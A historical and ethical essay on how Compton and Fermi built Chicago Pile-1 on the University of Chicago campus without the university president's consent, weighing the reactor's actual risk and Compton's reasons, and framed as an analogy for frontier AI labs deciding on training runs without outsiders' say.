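# Chicago Pile-1, Built Without the University President's Consent, as an Analogy for Frontier AI Labs

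## How the first reactor came to be built on a university campus

On 2 December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a racquets court under the stands of Stagg Field, the University of Chicago's old football stadium. Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project there, had approved the site without asking the university's president, Robert Hutchins. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now make a similar choice. They decide largely for themselves whether a training run (the computation that produces or improves a model) is safe enough to begin, and outsiders who would share the risk have no part in the decision. Few published sources compare the two cases on consent, and the value of the comparison depends a good deal on details that short accounts of the Chicago case tend to omit.

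Compton was a Nobel laureate and the university's dean of physical sciences. From early 1942 he directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, a secret wartime project on the campus. Its job was to build a working reactor and find out how to make plutonium, a possible bomb material, in larger reactors later. Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy in 1938 and then worked at Columbia University in New York, led the experiments. Hutchins, a lawyer, had been dean of Yale's law school before he became Chicago's president in 1929. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was the youngest president of any major American university up to then.

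Compton answered to two authorities. One was the S-1 Executive Committee, a government committee of scientists that oversaw the American atomic programme in 1942. James Conant, the president of Harvard, chaired it, and Compton was a member. The other was Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an engineer who took charge of the Manhattan Project, the Army's effort to build the bomb, on 23 September 1942. Groves said in an interview, kept by the oral-history archive Voices of the Manhattan Project, that he had known nothing about reactors until he took over.

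### Chain reactions, graphite and control rods

When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, the atom can split and release two or three new neutrons. If these split more atoms, the result is a chain reaction. But many neutrons leak out of the reactor or are absorbed by impurities or by the common form of uranium, which usually absorbs them without splitting.

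Physicists express the balance as the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k is 0.9, 100 fissions lead to 90, then 81, and the reaction dies away. If k is 1.1, they lead to 110, then 121, and the reaction grows until something stops it. When k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself at a steady rate, and the reactor is critical.

Neutrons leave a splitting atom very fast, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235. Neutrons slow down as they bounce off the carbon atoms in graphite, so Fermi's group set lumps of uranium in a large stack of graphite blocks, which Fermi called a pile. The graphite had to be extremely pure because even traces of boron absorb neutrons. Fermi's first pile, built at Columbia in September 1941, gave a k of only 0.87, so no amount of extra material in the same pattern would have made it sustain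 a chain reaction.

During 1942, better graphite and uranium raised the multiplication factor above 1. This factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, ignoring those that escape. From then on the pile only had to be big enough, because a bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. This affects who could have stopped the experiment, since a half-built pile cannot sustain a chain reaction and the builders could stack for days before it became dangerous.

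A control rod is a strip of material that absorbs neutrons. The pile's rods were made of cadmium sheet nailed to wood. With the rod in, k stays below 1, and it rises as an operator draws the rod out. In an essay reprinted in the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi compared the pile to a rubbish heap that catches fire from within, and the rods to a pipe of cold water run through the heap.

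### From the Argonne Forest to Stagg Field

At the start of 1942, several universities were doing overlapping work on chain reactions, and Compton decided to bring it together in Chicago. The Army's internal history of the project, Manhattan District (1946), lists Chicago's advantages: a central location far from the coasts, available buildings, physicists and chemists in the Midwest, and less scarce housing than elsewhere. Compton could also rely on the university administration's goodwill.

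None of this required a working reactor on campus. Compton at first intended to keep building experimental piles there, but the S-1 Executive Committee, of which he was a member, turned down a campus reactor. According to the Nuclear Museum, it decided that Fermi's pile would be safer in the Argonne Forest, a nature preserve some twenty miles southwest of the city. Compton had noticed the land on a horseback ride early in the year, and in June an Army engineer, Colonel Marshall, formally selected it. The Army leased 1,088 acres for one dollar. The site was chosen for its isolation, though accounts differ on the reason. Manhattan District cites "security reasons" for keeping such work away from population centres, whereas the Department of Energy's *Production Reactor (Pile) Design* describes Argonne as the place "where the hazards would be minimized".

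The new building was due on 20 October but ran late. Stone & Webster, the engineering firm in charge, had trouble finding skilled workers and materials, and union workers then took action over its hiring of non-union labour, according to the encyclopedia article *Metallurgical Laboratory*. Norman Hilberry, Compton's deputy, recalled "some labor troubles and various other things" in an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project. By late October the workers were on strike and the site clearly would not be ready before the end of the year, according to the University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*. The builders finished early in 1943.

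Between mid-September and mid-November, two groups under Herbert Anderson and Walter Zinn built sixteen small test piles beneath the stands at Stagg Field, all too small to become critical. By early November the graphite and uranium for the full pile were arriving, but the building meant to hold it wasn't ready, so Fermi proposed to Compton that they build it under the stands instead. Compton agreed, relying on a calculation that the reaction would grow slowly enough for people to control. The crews laid the first blocks on 16 November and worked in two twelve-hour shifts until the evening of 1 December, when the pile stood 57 layers high.

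A letter Compton wrote on a train near Sacramento complicates the account in which a strike forced him to improvise the campus site within days. The recipient was almost certainly Fermi, since Compton asks him to take full charge of the experiment and to use Zinn, if he wishes, to direct the construction. The dates of 12 and 20 October were still ahead when he wrote, and the choice of a Tennessee site for a later pile was recent news, which points to September 1942.

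Compton explains that Stone & Webster had refused to guarantee that the Argonne building would be ready by 20 October, so the laboratory had decided not to press for it. Then an Army captain told him that the Army was aiming for 12 October. Compton concluded that the first self-sustaining pile could run in the Argonne after all, with little or no delay and in better conditions than in the West Stands, and he sent word to go ahead.

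The stands at Stagg Field were already the alternative some weeks before Fermi's proposal, and for a short while they may have been the working plan. By "preferable", Compton may not have meant only that the Argonne was safer, since he also liked it because the team could go straight on there to a further experiment, in which the pile would heat itself. Still, he had compared the two sites and thought the campus was worse. By November the schedule had changed, and perhaps his confidence in Fermi's figures had too. The letter also makes it hard to argue that there was no time to speak to Hutchins, although Compton may well have thought in September that the question would never come up.

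### Who was told, and when

The S-1 Executive Committee met on 14 November, two days before the stacking began. It approved a recommendation to build the plutonium reactor at full scale without a pilot plant, although nobody had yet made a reactor work. At the same meeting, Compton disclosed that he was building the experimental pile on the University of Chicago campus. Conant, who was president of Harvard, turned white, according to a later account by Kenneth Nichols, an Army engineer who worked under Groves.

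The accounts disagree about Groves's role. In the official version, which the Energy Department published and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reproduces, Compton made the decision without informing the committee or Groves. The department adds that Compton did not ask Groves or the university for approval because he feared they would refuse.

Groves's memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, gives a more orderly account, in a passage excerpted in Isegoria's *He was invited by Compton on the ground that he was the…* (2025). Pure graphite had come in sooner than expected, and Compton asked, "Why wait for Argonne?" Groves saw no reason to wait except the danger to the surrounding community. If the pile exploded, he wrote, "no one knew just how far the danger would extend". He told Compton how he felt but did not interfere, and he stayed away from the first test so his worry would not show.

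Both versions could be roughly true. Groves does not date the conversation, and it could have taken place at the 14 November meeting or soon after, with Compton presenting a decision he had already made as a suggestion. If the two versions conflict, the official one is more likely. Groves was writing long afterwards and had some reason to remember a subordinate who consulted him, while the Energy Department's historians had no obvious reason to make Compton look insubordinate. The difference matters less for the question of consent, because in both versions Groves knew of the plan about two weeks before the experiment, disliked it, and let it proceed.

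Over several days, Groves and a committee of scientists, including Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, reviewed the plan and concluded that the pile posed little danger and rested on sound theory. They were also responding to British scientists who doubted that such a reactor would yield plutonium, so the review covered the programme's prospects as well as Chicago's safety. The committee's members belonged to the bomb project and wanted it to succeed. If the review began right after the meeting, as the official account implies, crews were already laying graphite while it went on.

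Groves had particular reason to be careful. On his first visit to the laboratory, in October, the physicists showed him a calculation of how much material a bomb would need. He noticed that ten to the minus six had become ten to the minus five from one line to the next, and the man at the blackboard rubbed out the mistake with a finger. When Groves asked how accurate the final figure was, he was told "a factor of ten". He later told an interviewer for Voices of the Manhattan Project that this did not give him "a feeling of confidence in their arithmetic". The calculations for the pile were different and rested on months of measurement, but Groves had seen how these people worked when they were unsure, and he could have insisted that they build the pile at the Argonne.

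Groves or Conant's committee could have stopped the work at almost any time before the last layers went on, because an unfinished pile cannot run. The government was paying for the work, Groves commanded the project, and the civilian research office to which Conant's committee belonged still supervised the laboratory's contract. Compton did not tell his superiors at first, but they found out while they could still have stopped it.

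Hutchins, by contrast, had agreed to host war research whose details he could not expect to hear, in a building he had good reason to think was suitable. After war broke out in Europe in 1939, he offered the government the full resources of the university, which then took on the secret research under a government contract. The university gave the physicists the West and North Stands of Stagg Field, which were free because Hutchins had abolished the football team. It gave the chemists laboratories elsewhere, and eventually moved all its own activities out of Eckhart and Ryerson Halls.

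How much he understood of that research is uncertain. He "might have had some vague notion" of it, and the vagueness was probably deliberate, according to Robert Rosner, a physicist at the university, in WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project's Work In Chicago?*. Rosner was speaking many decades later and was not there at the time.

No one asked Hutchins the specific question of whether the university would accept a reactor that might run out of control on its grounds if the physicists were wrong. Compton told Fermi to proceed without informing Hutchins, and later defended this in a memoir by arguing that Hutchins could not have judged the hazard and would have had to say no. The University of Chicago and WBEZ both quote Compton on the subject, but neither quotes a response from Hutchins. Hutchins may not have minded once he learned of it, but that would be forgiveness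 after the event and would not settle whether he should have had the choice. The university owned the stadium and could at least have objected to this use of it, but only if its president knew about the plan.

The people who lived nearby were even less involved in the decision. Stagg Field was in Hyde Park, a residential district on the South Side of what was then the country's second-largest city. Mayor Edward Kelly and the other city officials knew nothing of the work, according to Rosner, and residents knew only what they could see. WBEZ reports that a student, Margaret Shorgin, noticed construction near the old stadium and one day went into a familiar building to use the pay phone. Alarm bells rang, and a sailor blocked her way and asked what she was doing there. She worked out the reason after the war.

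Secrecy explains much of this. Consulting the neighbourhood would have risked word of an atomic programme reaching Germany. The Army was still guarding the secret in the spring of 1945, when the student newspaper printed half a line about Compton's research on atomic energy and officers collected every copy on campus and destroyed the printing plates. But secrecy cannot explain the silence towards Hutchins in the same way. His university already hosted the project, and one more private conversation with its president would have added little to the risk of a leak.

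Some of the people closest to the pile knew as little about it as the neighbours did. The laboratory had hired about thirty young men, high-school dropouts waiting for the draft, to help machine and stack the graphite, under strict orders not to talk about it. When the scientists left the West Stands on the afternoon of 2 December, a guard who had been on duty there asked Zinn whether something had happened inside.

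## How dangerous the experiment was

The calculation that persuaded Compton to accept the campus site proved correct. It relied on the small share of neutrons that are emitted after a delay, and on keeping the pile only just above critical.

### Why the reaction grew slowly

More than 99% of the neutrons from a splitting atom are prompt neutrons, which come out almost at once. The rest, about 0.65% for uranium-235, are delayed neutrons, which the fragments release seconds to minutes later. While k is only slightly above 1, the prompt neutrons can't keep the reaction growing by themselves, so it grows only as the delayed ones arrive.

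Fermi (1952) reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, written while the pile was still standing, that k was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed. At that value, 10,000 fissions lead to 10,006 in the next generation. In a graphite pile, a prompt neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to slow down and cause the next fission. If every neutron were prompt, the power would grow by 0.06% per generation and double after about 1,155 generations, or 1.2 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to control by hand.

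Delayed neutrons appear, on average, about 13 seconds after the fission. If 0.65% of the neutrons take 13 seconds and the others take a thousandth of a second, the average generation lasts about 0.085 seconds, and the same 1,155 generations take 98 seconds.

Fermi's measurements were close to this. He found that the intensity doubled roughly every minute with the cadmium fully out. He also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes for the intensity to grow 2.7-fold, which means it doubled in a little under a minute and a half. In popular accounts, the power doubled every two minutes. That figure may come from mistaking the relaxation time for the doubling time, though it could also be right for 2 December if the last rod was still partly in.

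Delayed neutrons no longer slow the growth once k passes about 1.0065. The pile is then prompt critical, meaning that the prompt neutrons alone sustain the growth. Fermi took the pile to 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. According to an early Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a graphite pile slightly above critical doubles its neutrons in minutes or perhaps seconds, which makes it easy to control, but a prompt reaction doubles them in a small fraction of a second.

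### Counting towards the critical layer

The most important precaution was to track how close the pile was to critical while the crews were still building it. Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself, and the pile multiplied them more as it grew. Each night the crews left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this measurement. In a material with a k of exactly 1, the result would stay the same as the pile grew. In the real pile it fell from 390 at the fifteenth layer to 149 at the thirty-sixth and 9.5 at the fifty-fourth. The curve reached zero at about the fifty-sixth layer, where the pile would become critical, and the crews stopped at the fifty-seventh.

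The original design called for about 75 layers because the physicists had underestimated the quality of their graphite and uranium. Building about one layer past the critical size raised k to 1.0006. Simple extrapolation suggests that another eighteen layers could have taken k past prompt critical with the rods out. A crew that followed the original design without counting neutrons along the way would have built a far more dangerous pile.

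The crews also put cadmium strips into the pile well before it could become critical. Once a day they carefully took the strips out to see how close the pile was to critical. Any one strip was enough to bring the finished pile below critical.

### The safeguards and the run of 2 December

For the test, the team had three sets of control rods. Electric motors drove the first, which people could operate from the balcony at the end of the court. The second was an emergency rod called "Zip", tied to the balcony rail by a rope. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope, which would let a weight pull the rod into the pile. George Weil, alone on the floor of the court, moved the third by hand.

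Besides the axe, the pile had an automatic shutdown system. Three neutron detectors each had their own circuit, and if any of them registered too high a level, it cut the current that held the safety rods out. A hundred-pound weight then pulled each rod in, which took about two seconds. A power failure would also have released the rods.

Harold Lichtenberger, Warren Nyer and Alvin Graves waited on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*, from Argonne National Laboratory, calls them the "suicide squad". Historians at the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information call the safeguards "a strange combination of the high-tech and the ad hoc".

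These measures protected well against a stuck rod or a broken motor. But they all worked by putting a neutron absorber into the pile, which took time, so none would have helped much against a reaction that grew a thousandfold in less than a second.

The team rehearsed its emergency roles and began withdrawing rods at about 9:45. At 10:37 Fermi told Weil to pull the last rod out until thirteen feet of it remained inside. The counters clicked faster, and Fermi pointed to the spot on the graph where the line would level off, which it did. Weil drew the rod out in further steps, and Fermi predicted the result each time.

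Just after 11:35, as the counters sped up again, the automatic safety rod slammed into the pile with a loud crash. Someone had set its trip point too low, but nothing else was wrong, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

The team resumed in the afternoon. At 3:20 they pulled the control rod out six inches, and the neutron count still levelled off. Fermi then asked for another foot and told Compton that this time the count would keep climbing. He calculated its rate of growth several times on his slide rule, and when the rate stayed constant, he announced that the reaction was sustaining itself.

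Sources disagree on how long the pile ran. The main text of the Department of Energy's history says it started at 3:25 and stopped at 3:53, after 28 minutes. A footnote puts the official start at 3:36, which would make the run 17 minutes. The Nuclear Museum, following the historian Richard Rhodes, gives less than five minutes, perhaps counting from Fermi's announcement rather than from the last pull of the rod. The sources also disagree on how the run ended. In the department's history, Fermi called "Zip in" and Zinn released the rod, but according to Fermi's report, the automatic safety device stopped the pile at about half a watt. Fermi's report is the better evidence because he wrote it soon afterwards.

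The pile's power probably rose by much less than the 16,000 times given in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a 2025 book about the dangers of AI. That figure matches a doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, which makes fourteen doublings, or a factor of 16,384. But Fermi's formula for converting foil counts into watts gives about three thousandths of a watt at 54 layers, when the pile was still too small to be critical. If its power was similar just before Weil's last pull, it needed only seven or eight doublings to reach half a watt.

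Most of the energy came in the last few minutes, so the total hardly depends on what happened earlier. A reaction that doubles every two minutes and ends at half a watt releases just under 90 joules, about enough to lift a nine-kilogram weight one metre. Releasing that much energy requires fissioning roughly a billionth of a gram of uranium, so the pile held almost no new radioactive material when it stopped.

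*Control rod worth, kinetics parameters and reactor period*, a paper from France's atomic energy commission (CEA), uses a modern computer model of the pile to calculate how far each rod had to come out before the pile became critical. The calculated positions agree fairly well with the ones Fermi's group recorded, which supports the group's measurements.

### The run at 200 watts

Ten days later, the team ran the pile again at about 200 watts. At that power, it released more energy each second than it had during the entire first run. The pile still had no radiation shield. Fermi explained that they could not go higher because they had to keep the radiation outside the building well below the dose doctors then considered tolerable.

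Fermi's group measured 50 milliroentgens a minute close to the pile and 0.05 on the nearer pavement of Ellis Street (the roentgen was the standard unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays). The street reading was a thousand times lower, but still fifty times the reading at a control point. A passer-by who spent an hour on that pavement would have received 3 milliroentgens, not counting any neutrons. That is less than a modern chest X-ray gives. The dose was trivial, but nobody walking on the street knew about it.

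The physicist Robert Rosner told WBEZ that the reactor's maximum output was 2 watts, about as much as a night light. The reactor produced about 0.5 watts on 2 December, but it reached about 200 watts on 12 December, in a run not mentioned in the interview.

The chemist Lawrence Bartell recalled getting "seriously irradiated" under the West Stands, but by radioactive solutions rather than the pile. He joined the project late in 1943, months after the Army had moved the pile to the Argonne. *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (Bartell, 2009) describes how he had been spinning highly radioactive solutions in a centrifuge, in a new laboratory under the stands that wasn't ready for use. When he got back to his own building, he set off the alarm on a radiation counter some fifty feet away, and the safety staff threw away his clothes. The accident is better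 evidence of how casually the wartime project handled radioactive chemicals than of how dangerous the reactor was.

### The worst case

The pile could not have exploded like an atomic bomb. A bomb has no time to slow its neutrons down, so its makers must first remove most of the common form of uranium, which would absorb too many of them (Hayes, 2017, *Applications of Nuclear Physics*). Nobody had done this to the uranium in the pile. Compton understood this and wrote, "We did not see how a true nuclear explosion could possibly occur." His colleague Herbert Anderson later quoted the passage in a talk (Anderson, 1973, *Three questions about the sustained nuclear chain reaction*).

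Crossing the 0.65% margin would have been extremely dangerous. A violent surge of heat would have wrecked the pile, possibly with a fire, but it would not have destroyed a city. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is misleading when it describes the margin as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes.

The pile might have gone out of control in two ways. In the slower one, every safeguard fails with the rods out, and k stays at 1.0006. If the power doubled once a minute from half a watt, it would reach about 500 watts after ten minutes and a megawatt after twenty-one. Scaled up from the readings of 12 December, the radiation at a megawatt would be 250 roentgens a minute beside the pile, a fatal dose in about two minutes, and a quarter of a roentgen a minute on the nearer pavement. But for most of that time someone could have stopped the reaction by walking over and pushing in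 a single strip of cadmium. Asked before the test how he would respond to an accident, Fermi said he would "walk away—leisurely", according to The University of Chicago Magazine. He was joking, but he would have had time to do so with growth this slow.

Heating would probably have stopped the slow runaway before anything melted. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a Nuclear Pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) reports that the physicists had already studied how warming would affect the pile's stability. An appendix to Fermi's report describes a "stable relationship" between temperature and k. According to the appendix, the operators of a later, hotter pile could raise the power simply by cooling it more, which makes sense only if k falls as a pile warms up. A drop in k of only 0.0006 would have ended the growth.

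This evidence is limited because the first pile never got hot, so its builders could have measured the effect only over small changes in temperature. Compton had hoped to run a test at the Argonne in which the pile heated itself.

The faster way would have needed something to raise k suddenly past prompt critical. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes a hypothetical in which an unknown effect pushes k to 1.02. The power would then double about twenty times a second. In the two seconds the safety rods took to go in, it could in principle double forty times, which is enough to melt the uranium if the power starts at half a watt. The rods would have started to work before they were fully in, and heating would have slowed the surge, but no one can be sure that either would have prevented melting.

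None of the known ways to add that much could have happened suddenly by accident. Extra layers took days to stack. Replacing the air in the pile with carbon dioxide would have raised k by about 1%, as Esposito and Pisanti note, because the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons. The team had hung a balloon-cloth tent around the pile to make this possible, but never used it.

Rhodes has described the danger as "a small Chernobyl". The comparison fits the type of accident, since the Chernobyl reactor also used graphite and was destroyed by a power surge. But an accident at the pile would have involved much less radioactive material. Melting all its uranium would take something like 50 billion joules, which is released by the fission of less than a gram. Chernobyl's reactor had been in service for more than two years and fissioned about three kilograms each day at full power.

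Fresh fission products are highly radioactive, and even a gram, scattered by a graphite fire in Hyde Park, could have killed people and emptied the neighbourhood. Most of that radioactivity fades within weeks, so the "Chicago Exclusion Zone" that If Anyone Builds It suggests would exist today seems very unlikely, unless the pile had somehow survived the surge and kept running at high power. Compton was more careful, worrying about the "enormous" amount of "potentially radioactive material" in the pile. On the first day, nearly all of that material was still only potentially radioactive.

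### What the theory could have missed

Compton's remaining worry was that some "new, unforeseen development" might appear at powers nobody had handled before. Later events show that it was reasonable.

In September 1944 the first full-scale plutonium reactor started up at Hanford, in Washington State, and soon shut itself down unexpectedly. A form of xenon produced by fission absorbs neutrons very strongly, and enough of it had built up to stop the chain reaction. Fermi and the physicist John Wheeler each worked out the cause. Even the people who understood reactors best had missed a large effect, though fortunately one that lowered k. The experiment under the stands could not have revealed it, because the Chicago pile never produced nearly enough power.

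The other surprise, a dangerous one, came in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would play no significant part in the explosion.

Fermi could stop the experiment partway if the readings looked odd, which the designers of a bomb test cannot do, and he planned the day around this. Each time, before Weil moved the rod, Fermi predicted what the instruments would show, and a wrong prediction would have been a reason to put the rods back. Most unknown effects would grow with the power, so they would probably have shown up as a bend in the curve of the readings while the pile was still producing a fraction of a watt. Fermi would not have caught an effect that did nothing up to some power level and then acted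 within a second, but no one had any particular reason to expect one.

Rosner told WBEZ that "today we know that there really was not a risk", but he wasn't sure that the scientists fully understood this at the time, and thought they were "probably taking a chance". His claim that there was no risk looks right for the experiment the team ran, but it is a little too strong if it covers every mistake they might have made, such as building to the original plan.

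In December 1942 the physicists had good measurements of how the pile behaved below critical and a theory that had predicted those measurements well. This justified thinking a disaster very unlikely, though they had no experience of any reactor above critical. Neither Fermi nor Compton seems to have estimated how unlikely a disaster was, so Compton would have had no figure to give Hutchins, the university's president, even if he had consulted him.

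## Compton's reasons for not asking, and the replies to them

Compton published his defence in 1956, in his memoir *Atomic Quest*. Anderson, in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, quotes the passage at length. Compton begins with the danger, since the experiment would take place "in the midst of a great city". He accepts that "every rule of organizational protocol" required him to go to Hutchins, his superior at the university, and then explains why he didn't:

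1. Hutchins "was in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved".
2. Going by the university's welfare, Hutchins could only have said no.
3. That answer would have been wrong.
4. So it would have been unfair to ask him, and Compton "assumed the responsibility" himself.

Compton concedes a lot in the second step, because if the university's welfare called for a refusal, then hosting the pile was against the university's interests, and protecting those interests was Hutchins's job. Compton presumably meant that the war mattered more. He may well have been right, but that decision belonged to someone with the authority to put the war ahead of the university. Compton was badly placed to make it because he was both a dean of the university and the director of the project that wanted to use its racquets court.

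### Could Hutchins have judged the risk?

Compton wrote, in a passage quoted by the University of Chicago, that he had "carefully checked" Fermi's figures. Very few people could check a calculation about delayed neutrons, and Hutchins was not one of them. That is a good argument for letting Compton settle the technical question.

Hutchins would have faced a different question, whether to accept a risk that physicists had described to him. A layman can ask useful questions about that, such as who else has checked the physicists' assessment, how much time they would lose by waiting for the Argonne, and whether they could run the experiment during the Christmas vacation, when the nearby buildings would be empty.

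Secrecy would have limited Hutchins to advisers from inside the atomic programme, so none of them would have been fully independent. But Groves was in much the same position. He also knew little about reactors, so if ignorance of physics disqualified Hutchins, it should have disqualified Groves too. Groves called in a committee of scientists, and someone could have shown Hutchins its conclusions.

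Compton's failure to consult the S-1 Executive Committee is harder to explain by the reasons he gave. Its members were scientists, and Conant, who chaired it, was a chemist. They were capable of judging the hazard, yet according to the official history they found out only after Compton had made the decision. Lack of expertise can't have been his reason for not telling them. It seems more likely that he expected everyone he left out to say no.

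### Would he have refused?

Compton's claim that no was "the only answer" Hutchins "could have given" looks too strong. Conant and Groves both disliked the plan when they heard it, and neither stopped it. Hutchins had offered the government the full resources of his university, so he might have agreed too, perhaps on conditions.

Even if Compton was right to expect a refusal and to think it mistaken, he could have appealed to someone higher up. Groves could have told Hutchins that the war required the experiment and either persuaded him or taken the blame for overruling him. At least one person outside the project would then have argued against the experiment.

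The best defence of Compton is that he was protecting Hutchins, who couldn't assess the risk. Hutchins would have shared the blame if he had agreed and the pile had failed, and he might have delayed the war effort without good reason if he had refused. This is probably what Compton meant by "unfair". But university presidents often have to decide things they don't fully understand, and Hutchins could have referred the question to Groves if he didn't want to decide it. Protecting Hutchins also did nothing for the students and neighbours, who had nobody else to represent them.

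### What waiting would have cost

Asking Hutchins would have taken one conversation. An appeal to Groves might have added a few days, judging by the November safety review, which took several. The delay would have been serious only if Hutchins had refused, nobody had overruled him and the team had waited for the Argonne building.

In November the laboratory expected the Argonne building to be ready around the end of the year. At Stagg Field, the first run came sixteen days after the crews started stacking. At the same pace, a pile begun at the Argonne on 1 January would have run on about 17 January, six and a half weeks later than the actual first run. Anderson writes that the building was complete by the time the team took the first pile apart, at the end of February. If the building had not been usable until 1 March, the delay would have been about three and a half months.

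Much of the programme would have gone ahead anyway. According to Atomic Archive, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium reactors on 1 December, the day before the run. The designers would have lost some weeks of measurements that mattered. Anderson remembered the pile as a marvellous instrument, so sensitive that the team could measure the effect of temperature on k by opening a window to let in cold air.

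The laboratory also had reasons to hurry. Charles Stine, a DuPont executive, had told Groves that he gave the scheme no more than one chance in a hundred. Compton "practically blew his top", his deputy, Norman Hilberry, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norman Hilberry’s Interview (1965)*. DuPont insisted on a review of the whole programme, and the laboratory wanted to have a working pile when the reviewers returned to Chicago. It succeeded on the day they returned, and Compton invited one of them, DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt, to watch. Hilberry said the important thing was to have finished "while that goddamn committee was there". Compton had also promised in May that there would be a chain reaction by 1 January 1943.

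Groves appointed the review committee on 18 November, two days after the stacking began, so its visit can't have determined where the pile was built. But DuPont may have had doubts before then, and Hilberry counted the review among the reasons for building under the stands. Anderson believed the demonstration convinced Greenewalt that DuPont should build the reactors. So some of what Compton gained by not waiting was an advantage for his own laboratory, whose method was competing with other ways of making bomb material.

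The fear of a German bomb was still real. German chemists had discovered fission, and according to Argonne National Laboratory's history, Germany's lead in neutron research was "on everyone's mind". Alvin Graves, one of the men who later stood above the pile with the cadmium solution, came in unexpectedly one morning because he couldn't sleep for thinking that the Nazis were pushing ahead. People who believed this thought six weeks could decide the war.

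We now know that the Germans were far behind. They had given up on graphite after testing impure samples, and they never built a reactor that went critical. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American bomb test, so the weeks saved in Chicago made no difference to the race with Germany. According to Byers (2002), *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, fear of a German bomb was already easing in 1943, as the Germans retreated after Stalingrad.

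Compton knew none of this in November 1942, and it would be wrong to blame him for that. His beliefs gave him a strong reason to want the pile running by December, but much less reason to avoid a conversation that would have taken an afternoon.

### Taking responsibility for other people's risk

Compton stood at the controls with Fermi during the test, according to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. His presence is good evidence that he believed the figures, but if he had been wrong, he could not have made up for the damage to the neighbours.

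Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, covers the legal side of this problem. In the 1868 English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the court held that people who keep something dangerous on their land do so at their own peril. If it escapes and does damage, they must pay, even if they were careful. The threat of paying encourages care, but it stops working when the harm is larger than anyone could pay for, and Johnson writes that such risks are "at everyone's peril".

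The worst accident in Hyde Park would have been far smaller than the global disasters that most concern Johnson, but it would still have caused far more damage than a professor could pay for. The neighbours would also have had trouble suing the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue it for negligence, was not passed until 1946, and in 1987 a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover radiation injuries from atmospheric bomb tests. The neighbours might instead have sued the university, which owned the stadium, and this is another reason its president had an interest in being asked.

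Johnson also uses the economists' idea of moral hazard, which is that people who benefit from a risk while others bear part of the possible harm tend to take more of it than is good for everyone. One of his examples is the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the upper deck of a space shuttle during re-entry to see the view. His assigned seat was beside the escape hatch, which he was supposed to open for the crew in an emergency. Mullane put his own life at risk, but he also raised the risk for the four other astronauts, who got nothing out of it.

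Compton's presence in the room is open to the same objection. He might reasonably have risked his own life on the project's success, but that didn't entitle him to risk the lives of people on the next street. The comparison is slightly unfair to Compton, because the neighbours would have benefited from beating Germany to the bomb, whereas Mullane's crewmates gained nothing from his view. But the neighbours had no say in whether that benefit was worth the risk.

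### Johnson's case for outside review

Johnson, a law professor, writes mainly about American government agencies that run dangerous experiments and decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. He points out that regulators often step in when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet in 2000 a government laboratory switched on a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, after one risk model had given an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for the chance of destroying the Earth. The laboratory's safety report called this "a comfortable margin of error", though the limit was later lowered to 1 in 100,000.

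Johnson calculates that a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. The model gave only an upper limit, so the real risk could have been far smaller or zero, but it is still odd to call that limit comfortable.

He gives several reasons to distrust such judgments besides moral hazard. Agencies protect their programmes, and scientists who raise alarms may damage their careers. Experts also tend to be more overconfident than other people, and working in groups doesn't reliably correct this.

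In his article, he lists the Chicago pile among other cases of nuclear physicists being too sure of themselves. In 1934 Fermi dismissed the chemist Ida Noddack's suggestion that uranium might split. At the first bomb test, in 1945, George Kistiakowsky expected an explosion of about one kiloton and stood in the open five miles away. The yield was 18.6 kilotons.

Some of what happened in Chicago fits Johnson's thesis well. The people who assessed the risk were eager for the experiment to go ahead, and Hilberry's story about the committee is better evidence of this than anything Johnson cites on the pile. Compton could also be overconfident. In a letter to Groves, he put the chance of producing plutonium at 99% and the chance of a successful bomb at 90%, with the first delivery in 1944. In a memoir excerpted in Isegoria, Groves wrote that this was "not at all justified by the existing knowledge".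 The bomb did work, but later than Compton predicted.

But Johnson goes too far when he says that the physicists "disregarded" the possibility of a runaway reaction. They built several safeguards against it, and Compton worried about effects nobody had foreseen. Fermi had dismissed Noddack largely on intuition, but he had measured the pile's behaviour for months, and he was right about it.

The November review adds a little to the evidence against Johnson. A group of insiders assessed the risk and reached the right answer within days, but Compton had not asked for the review and the reviewers all worked for the programme. The government's own historians later called the decision a "gamble", even after Fermi's assurances.

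Johnson proposes letting courts hear challenges to such experiments and, if necessary, forbid the experiments in advance. There is some precedent for this. In 1946 a court stopped a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up the ground beneath a railway, even though it accepted that a disaster was unlikely. Johnson argues that judges wouldn't need to follow the physics, because they could look for signs of self-interest or haste in the scientists' risk assessment.

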